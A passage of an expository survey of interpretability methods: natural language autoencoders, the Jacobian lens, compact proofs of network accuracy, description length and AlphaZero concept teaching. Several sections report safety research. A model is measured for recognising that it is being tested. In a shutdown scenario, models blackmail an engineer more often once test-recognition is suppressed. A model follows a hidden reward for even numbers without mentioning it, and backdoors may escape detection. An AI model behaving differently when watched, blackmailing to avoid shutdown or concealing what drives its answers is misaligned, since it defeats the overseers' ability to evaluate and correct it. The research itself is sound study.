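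Some disagreements between explanations matter only for certain purposes. A circuit diagram that leaves out B is good enough for a monitor that reads A, but not for an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour. In the dispute over Makelov, Lange and Nanda's illusion, Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that an explanation can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model even if the intervention works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Usefulness is a reasonable standard for steering, but not for a claim about how the model ordinarily reaches its answers.

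Two labels can also make the same predictions about a network but lead people to treat it differently. "Deception" and "withholding" might do this for the earlier feature that is active when an assistant is about to withhold something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who can't separate several explanations report all of them. Here they could report that the assistant withholds the information when the feature is active and states it when the feature is gone, which fits both labels.

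## Explanations that a model writes in ordinary language

A label such as "deception" or "withholding" describes one feature, and someone has to choose it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method in which a language model writes a few paragraphs about a whole activation. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, says that trained researchers have to interpret the output of older tools, whereas the new method "does speak for itself". The text is easier to read than a list of features, but it can still be false.

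### From activation to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from this explanation alone.

The researchers give the verbaliser an activation by putting it into a prompt in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received an activation there, so the researchers begin with a *warm start*. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a model would be using to predict what comes next. Claude is given the text but not the activation, so its descriptions are informed guesses.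 The verbaliser then learns to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the explanations that led to smaller errors more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations at the same time. The researchers track progress by the *fraction of variance explained*:

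FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and m is the average activation. Suppose three activations were the single numbers 2, 4 and 6, with an average of 4. Always guessing 4 would give squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which total 8. Reconstructions of 3, 4 and 5 would give squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which total 2, so the FVE would be 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

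This objective does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start trains the verbaliser to write readable descriptions, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from drifting too far from them.

### Checking the text

The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which the order of the paragraphs or an odd choice of synonym carried information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. Shortening the explanations to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but shortening also removes content. These results are evidence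 against a code that depends on wording, but they can't rule out one that depends on meaning. If a verbaliser always described texts about dogs as about baking, the French version would contain the same mistake, and the reconstructor could still learn to read "baking" as "dogs".

The researchers also compared the explanations with the sparse autoencoder features active on the same tokens and found strong agreement. However, the explanations are often more specific than the features can support. For example, a feature for Korean history fits an explanation that mentions a particular Korean king, whether or not the king appears in the text.

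A third check used five tasks in which the researchers had good reason to expect an activation to contain certain information, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. The explanations became more useful for these tasks during training, though sometimes only a little. On one task, for example, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent.

The most direct check is to compare each claim with the text the model was reading. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of claims about a text's general theme were right, compared with 28 percent for named people or things and 24 percent for details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting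 a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this trend was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

All these percentages are for claims about the text. An explanation may also include claims about the model, such as that it suspects a trick, which no passage can confirm. This check therefore can't show whether claims about the model are more or less accurate than claims about the text.

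Researchers can still get good ideas from an unreliable explanation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. In one such case, NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, which could have suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which are good evidence for the suspicion even if many other sentences in the explanations were wrong.

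### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used explanations to steer the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. At the end of that line, the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the reconstructor R on both versions. They then added a multiple of the difference,

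Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation),

to the model's activation at that point. About half of the attempts succeeded, and the couplet then usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 didn't change at all, though the same procedure worked consistently in the older Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

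Because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the steering may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanations to describe a penalty for even numbers. Steering with the difference between the original and edited versions made odd answers much more common, and worked better than steering in a random direction. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's answers, and the behaviour was hard to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

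Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that affects the model as the wording suggests. But a person who had never seen the activation could write one text about a rabbit and another about a mouse, and the difference between the reconstructions of those texts might steer the model equally well. Comparing this procedure with the one used in the experiments would show how much the verbaliser's reading of the activation contributes to the steering.

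### An autoencoder trained on false statements

If the objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, any truth in them may come from Claude's guesses during the warm start. Other researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by training several NLAs that differed only in what Claude had written.

In the first version, every description ended with a sentence containing the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 of its 780 steps. In the second, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, and after 200 steps only 0.6 percent of explanations still mentioned the city. Explanations in these experiments were limited to 150 tokens, and words about Carthage carried no information about the activation, so the verbaliser did better by using those tokens for something else.

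False statements can still carry information if they vary with the text. For the third version, the researchers told Claude to identify what a model would attend to and then write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude didn't manage to make everything false, and usually quoted the last word of the text correctly.

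The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the finished NLAs' claims about 1,000 new passages. They called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the passage, because nobody knows which claims are true of the model's computation.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
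| Plausible claims after the warm start (%) | 21 | 0.08 |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning (%) | 7.6 | 0.7 |

The NLA that began with false statements ended up reconstructing almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3 percent of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA's claims became less plausible as its reconstruction improved.

The researchers offer two hypotheses. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details. Explanations usually end with a paragraph about the last token, and earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly matters. An NLA trained only on such final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The other hypothesis is that the false claims follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. This would resemble *subliminal learning*, in which a language model trained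 on number sequences from another model picks up that model's favourite animal, although the sequences contain no mention of animals.

The second hypothesis is possible because the FVE measures only whether the text carries information that this reconstructor can use, and consistently false text can carry as much of it as true text. If the verbaliser applies a reversible rule to every explanation, such as swapping "dogs" and "baking" everywhere, and the reconstructor undoes the rule before reading, every reconstruction stays the same, and so does the FVE. The reconstructor's role here is like that of the flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, which could make almost any algorithm fit. In practice, the penalty for drifting favours whichever way of writing the verbaliser learned in the warm start.

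In another quick experiment, the warm start trained the verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of describing it. When the reconstructor received the real 64 tokens, its FVE was 0.81, higher than that of any complete NLA in these experiments, even though a quotation is not an interpretation. After reinforcement learning, the verbaliser produced loose imitations of the passage, and the FVE was 0.67. For a passage about paleo diet recipes, it invented advice about low-carbohydrate cooking that ended in "macaron", the passage's real last token.

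These experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 training documents, whereas Anthropic had used 100,000 for the same model. Even the normal version was right far less often than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, whose rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. With a larger model, reinforcement learning might therefore make the explanations more accurate, or reduce their accuracy less. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a high FVE doesn't guarantee true explanations. The Opus 4.6 NLA also supports this conclusion, because it was right more often than either Qwen version in the table despite its lower FVE of about 0.61, though the two groups of researchers judged claims on different texts with different graders.

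Researchers can reward accuracy separately from reconstruction when they can check an explanation's claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) added a fact-checking reward while training an NLA on Qwen 3.6-27B. The NLA invented fewer names and still preserved the information needed for reconstruction. However, the reward counted only exact matches, and no comparable reward exists for claims about what the model suspects or plans.

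### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

People who test models for safety need to know whether a model recognises a test, because a model that does may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA explanation included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

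Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly verify whether the model suspected a test, so they made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether their measurement moved the same way. For each transcript, they took explanations of 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a language model judge whether each explanation referred to being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97 percent of the time.

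The researchers first compared tests with ordinary use. The measurement classified the model as aware of being tested in two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. The researchers took this 4 percent as an approximate error rate. On 10 of 16 tests, they found awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

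Second, they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six tests they tried. Third, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

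This agreement is evidence that the measurement tracks something related to suspicion. If the explanations had mentioned tests at random, the three changes would not have moved the results so consistently. But the measurement could also be tracking how much a passage resembles a test, since realistic wording reduces both this resemblance and the model's reason for suspicion. Steering doesn't separate the two either, because the researchers obtained the steering direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that didn't. Adding this direction puts the idea of a test into the activations, and the NLA can detect that idea whether or not the model believes it is being tested. The two coding sessions show the difference, because a model helping someone design a test has to represent tests without believing it is in one.

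The measured rate means little by itself, as the researchers acknowledge. If each explanation independently had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5 percent of transcripts would wrongly count as aware with 50 tokens explained per transcript, and about 39 percent with 500. The measurement can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, and even explanations of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. An explanation that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one.

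To calibrate the measurement, researchers would need cases where they have independent evidence of what the model believes. They might train a model to use a harmless phrase whenever it believes it is being tested, then compare how often the phrase appears with how often the NLA's output indicates awareness. Such training could change how the model represents tests, so the result might not apply to other models. Without this calibration, researchers can use the measurement to judge which of two tests looks more artificial to a model, but not to estimate the probability the model assigns to either being a test.

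### The Jacobian lens

An NLA can use any wording to describe an activation. A simpler method, the *Jacobian lens*, lists single words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues) introduced it in July 2026.

Suppose that a researcher makes a tiny change to an activation halfway through the model. The change spreads through the later layers and slightly alters the final activation, from which the model predicts its next token. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that records how each part of the earlier activation affects each part of the final one. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts, and over every pair consisting of a token and the same or a later token. With J for this average, the lens is

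lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h)),

where U is the matrix that the model itself uses to score every token in its vocabulary, "norm" adjusts the scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging shrinks effects that depend on one text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in each of 1,000 texts, while a push in another direction raises it by 20 in one text and has no effect in the other 999. The averages are 0.5 and 0.02, so the lens associates "spider" much more strongly with the first direction. The researchers call content that the lens identifies this way *verbalisable*, meaning that the model is disposed to put it into words if the occasion arises.

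The lens finds words that appear neither in the prompt nor in the answer. Given an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens ranks "spider" high in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

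### How little of the activity is ready for words

At any one token, about 25 of the lens's directions are noticeably active. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use the term *J-space component* for the part of an activation that a few such directions can express. They found that this component never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance.

This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers derived directions for whole concepts by asking the model about each one, without using the lens. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a typical concept's direction. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. Swapping only the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping everything else did so in 5 percent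 of trials, and that rate fell to zero when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

Other abilities hardly depend on it. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token barely changed the model's scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. When the removal covered enough layers, however, its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell close to zero.

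The 10 percent figure refers to variance, which measures how much the numbers vary, not how much they matter. It also covers only what this lens can find. The lens has one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but has no direction for "prompt injection". In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing verbalisable or the lens fails to read them.

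The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a person becomes conscious of information when it is available to many parts of the brain at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, call the discovery a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They see many parallels with the brain, including reportability and limited capacity, but also point out differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely. They write that the paper they discuss had yet to demonstrate this fully, although analyses added after their first draft found something similar. They also suspect that the figure of 25 is too high, because several words can describe one idea. Later measurements suggested only one or two coherent ideas per layer, and about six in total.

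Dehaene and Naccache also point out that people can report some of their slow, step-by-step reasoning accurately, but in many other situations invent explanations for what they did. They think the J-space may have a similar limit, and cite the earlier finding that Claude described adding two numbers by the school method when it had used a different one. If they are right, even an accurate list of what a model is ready to report could give a misleading picture of how it reached an answer.

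In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda reports reproducing the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda is persuaded that models have a shared working memory for intermediate results, but thinks the lens only approximates it. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false alarms, and considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

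Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5's activations during a blackmail test. The model then stated that the situation was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The researchers conclude that recognising the test had been holding back some bad behaviour. Nanda thinks the effect is probably partly real, but notes that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words. Its later reasoning might therefore have changed because the words were missing from the text it had already written. Blocking the same words in the output without changing the activations would help to separate the two explanations.

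### What language can reach

NLAs explain 60 to 80 percent of an activation's variance and the J-space component at most 10 percent, but these figures don't show that NLAs describe far more of the activation than the lens does. The figures come from different calculations and, more importantly, the reconstructor is itself a language model. Given an explanation that quotes or imitates the passage, it can repeat much of the processing that the original model performed on the real passage, including grammar and other details that the explanation never mentions. The reconstructor that worked from 64 quoted tokens did this. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the explanation describes 70 percent of what the activation contains.

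Content that a model can't put into words may still be easy for people to describe. When Claude continues a text with lines of equal width, it breaks them in about the right place, yet no numbers appear in the lens. If someone asks how long the line is, numbers appear and the model can report one. By studying activations directly, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues had already found that a model represents this count as a position along a curve. So the model wasn't ready to report the count until asked, but the count wasn't an untranslatable concept in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. The reverse can also happen. The lens sometimes produces words that nobody can make sense of, which may reflect noise or something people don't yet understand.

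NLAs may capture some of the content that the lens misses. They can produce whole phrases, and they may decode information that a model stores nonlinearly, which the lens and most probes would overlook. But an explanation of one activation can't reveal how the model's representations are arranged or what algorithm it uses. For the network that adds numbers on circles, a perfect verbaliser might output that the sum is 7 without mentioning a circle.

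Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some safety-relevant information may be in a form no verbaliser can express. A model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, might be unable to name the trigger even though other methods could detect it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues have a similar concern about bad behaviour that training has reinforced until it is automatic, because automatic tasks can bypass the J-space. In either case, a researcher who relied only on methods that produce words might find nothing suspicious.

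## Tests that do not start from human concepts

Researchers can describe what a network does without naming its concepts, using an equation, a simplified copy of the network or a set of examples. They can test this description without asking whether a label fits. For instance, they might check whether it allows a short proof that the network is accurate, shortens a record of the network's activity, or helps a learner make the same choices as the network. People still have to decide what counts as accurate, what language the record is in and who the learner is.

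### Proofs that reward understanding

Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation of a network by how much of this computation it saves. They use the explanation to write a program, called a verifier, that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. The calculation assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so the bound is still true when the explanation is bad, but it is low.

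They tried this on 151 small transformers, each trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. Each one attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. When a number increases by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 20 and 21, for example, the 21 gets roughly 77 percent of the attention.

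There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off.

| What the proof uses | Calculations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| How the network divides into parts, and which parts matter | 34 million | 95.3 |
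| Also how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2 |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much lower because the explanation it relies on is only approximately true. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

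Small errors are the main difficulty for these proofs. Suppose a proof ignores 100 effects of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they will usually add up to about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could be reliable, and researchers could be right about how it works, even if there is no short proof of either.

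### Two accounts of the same networks

The best case for the method comes from a dispute about networks that learn to combine rearrangements, which ordinary tests had not settled. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name that single one. Mathematicians call such a system a *group*. Another example is addition modulo 113, which a network can carry out on circles.

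*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into an answer. On this account, the circles are a special case of this algorithm.

Stander and colleagues recreated the setup exactly for *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. On their account, each neuron's output depends on a simple fact about the result, such as whether the second card ends up in fourth place. If it does, the neuron's two inputs cancel out; otherwise, the neuron adds support to the 96 rearrangements that put the card elsewhere. The right answer gets support from every active neuron, while wrong answers don't get support from some of them.

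Both accounts are easy to follow, and Stander and colleagues also tested their card-checking account by intervening on their networks. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results still supported it. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it.

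Wu and colleagues found that both accounts correctly described individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons worked together. The first left the crucial step, in which the neurons multiply the matrices, unexplained. The second did not specify how large the weights should be. Many choices of weights would make a neuron's inputs cancel when they should, but some of these would also make them nearly cancel when they shouldn't, and a network with those weights would perform badly.

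Their own account starts from a set of points that the rearrangements permute among themselves. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For five cards, they can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and the network then needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. The account explains what both earlier groups had seen in single neurons. It also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learn one four-dimensional kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The rarer kind needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons.

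To test this account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a verifier that works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far it scores the right answer above the best wrong one. The explanation implies that this lead is the same for every input, so one input is enough.
3. Calculate how much of that lead the real network's deviations could remove.
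4. Count the inputs for which some of the lead must remain. The real network is certain to be right on these.

If the lead is 4 and the deviations could remove at most 3, the network must answer correctly. If they could remove 5, the verifier counts the input as a failure, even if the network answers correctly.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. A verifier they built from the card-checking account guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network.

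Wu and colleagues also learned from the failed proofs that their new explanation was incomplete for some networks. When they inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many did not fit the explanation, for instance because some of the pairs of points had no neuron. The 55 networks without such departures had an average guarantee of 91.7 percent.

However, a guarantee of 0 percent doesn't refute an explanation. Someone has to translate the informal explanation into a verifier, and a more skilful translation of the card-checking explanation might have produced a higher guarantee. Wu and colleagues accept this, and regard a high guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation but a low one as only weak evidence against it.

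### What a proof leaves open

The verifier does not depend on what the words in an explanation mean to people. The guarantees would have been the same if Wu and colleagues had replaced every technical term with a nonsense word. A high guarantee therefore supports claims about a network's structure and the role of its parts, but it is not evidence for or against the human labels given to them.

Human concepts can still enter through the statement of the theorem. Gross and colleagues can prove a bound on any aspect of performance that has a formal definition. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" is easy to define formally, but "the assistant does not deceive the user" has no agreed formal definition, so a proof about deception would be only as good as the definition it used.

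A proof also doesn't necessarily identify a single explanation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that current formal methods certify how a model or circuit behaves without identifying a unique correct circuit. Two different simplifications of a network could both yield short proofs with strong guarantees.

For now, size is the main practical limit. Researchers had to write the early proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work using a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The proof tracks the largest possible error from layer to layer:

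εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply an existing error, and tₗ is the new error that the description introduces there. If every layer can double the existing error and the description adds 0.1 at each layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They could prove something useful about a single layer of neurons, but the guarantee for the whole model was worthless. Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron simultaneously, so they trained crosscoders so that one feature would dominate each neuron. In one layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63 percent of what the full set of features recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.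 This should make the proofs tighter, but not yet tight enough for the whole model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides a different guarantee. Its algorithms find circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, so the guarantee covers every small change to a picture within that region, including untested ones. This is stronger than a test on samples, but it applies only within the chosen region. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, both lines of work were still limited to small models as of August 2026.

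### Counting the bits

A compact proof rewards an explanation for saving calculations. The *minimum description length* principle rewards it for saving bits. It gives an explanation E of some data D the score

L(E) + L(D | E),

where L(E) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and L(D | E) is the number needed to record the data for somebody who already has it. The explanation with the lowest total wins. A vague explanation is cheap to state but leaves many exceptions to record, while one that lists every case has no exceptions but costs as much as the data.

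*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the principle to sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries can be compared this way without naming any of their features, and the comparison can favour a dictionary that looks worse by other standards. Suppose that recording an active feature takes enough bits to pick it out of the dictionary, plus 6 bits for its value. In a dictionary of 1,024 features, picking one out takes 10 bits, so an activation that uses 20 features takes 20 × 16 = 320 bits to record. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, picking one out takes 16 bits, so the same activation takes 15 × 22 = 330 bits even if it now uses only 15 features. The larger dictionary gives longer descriptions despite using fewer features at a time, and the dictionary itself also takes more bits to state.

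Gross and colleagues measured something similar in their networks. They counted how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe a network's behaviour fully, given the structure that a proof assumes. The count was about a billion without an explanation and about 16,000 with the explanation behind the 95.3 percent guarantee. These counts are in numbers rather than bits and don't include the assumed structure, but they show how much a good explanation can compress a network.

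L(E) depends on the choice of language because an idea that takes one word in one language may take many in another. The imagined "deception" feature is active on 100 of 1,000 passages. For somebody who knows which passages people call deceptive, recording the feature's activity takes about 126 bits. Suppose the feature exactly matches a category that English has no word for but can define in 30 words. Suppose also that another language has one word for this category and needs 30 words to define deception. Each word takes 10 bits. The table gives the total number of bits for the 1,000 passages and for 10,000 passages with the same proportions.

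| Explanation | English, 1,000 | Other language, 1,000 | English, 10,000 | Other language, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 469 | 4,690 | 4,690 |
| Deception | 136 | 426 | 1,272 | 1,562 |
| The exact category | 300 | 10 | 300 | 10 |

With 1,000 passages, an English speaker should prefer "deception" and a speaker of the other language should prefer the exact category, even though both have counted correctly. With 10,000 passages, the exceptions count so heavily against "deception" that both should prefer the exact category. The English speaker should switch at about 2,300 passages.

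The shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is. That number is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. So if one explanation keeps producing exceptions and another doesn't, the second will give a shorter description of the data in either language once there is enough data. But the fixed number can be very large, and if two explanations make identical predictions, they always have the same exceptions, so only the choice of language can decide which one is simpler.

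Researchers also have to decide what the person receiving the description already has. If that person has the network itself, "active whenever the network makes it active" is a perfect explanation that takes very few bits, but it is useless. Once researchers have fixed the language and the receiver's knowledge, anyone who counts the bits will get the same total. The score is therefore objective given those choices, but it can't show that they were the right ones.

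### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A person may be able to use an idea that nobody has put into words. Chess is a good place to test this because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside the program for concepts that chess players already had and found many strong matches.

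A later study of a different chess network suggests that such matches may cover only part of what a network represents. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

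Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not have. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with poorer ones, and searched for a direction v in its activations that used as few neurons as possible and satisfied

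v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activation along a poorer one. The direction therefore stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For other plans they reversed the inequality, to find something that AlphaZero was avoiding. They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late.

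To find the useful directions, the researchers first tried teaching each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions. They trained it on some positions that illustrated the idea and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games did not account for them better than human games did, which left fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates. The second filter shows only that an idea is less evident in human games, since a grandmaster could know an idea and rarely use it.

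Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the ideas. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers did not name or describe any of the ideas for them. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
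| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. If each idea is treated as one observation, however, the standard error calculated from their counts is at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less certain than they report. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

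It is also unclear what caused the gain. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier stage, they checked for this by also training the AI student on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions would have provided the same comparison, but very few players are this strong.

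### New words

Schut and colleagues avoided the need for a shared vocabulary by teaching with examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose creating one. In terms of description length, a new word changes the coding language, so an idea that used to take a paragraph can be stated in a word and easily combined with others. They also hope that new words will make researchers more careful. A reader told that a model has a "sentiment" neuron will probably assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. Calling the model's concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind the reader that the two may differ.

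Hewitt and colleagues add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays the same, so its answers to prompts without the word do not change. They train on prompts that contain the word, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred answers more likely.

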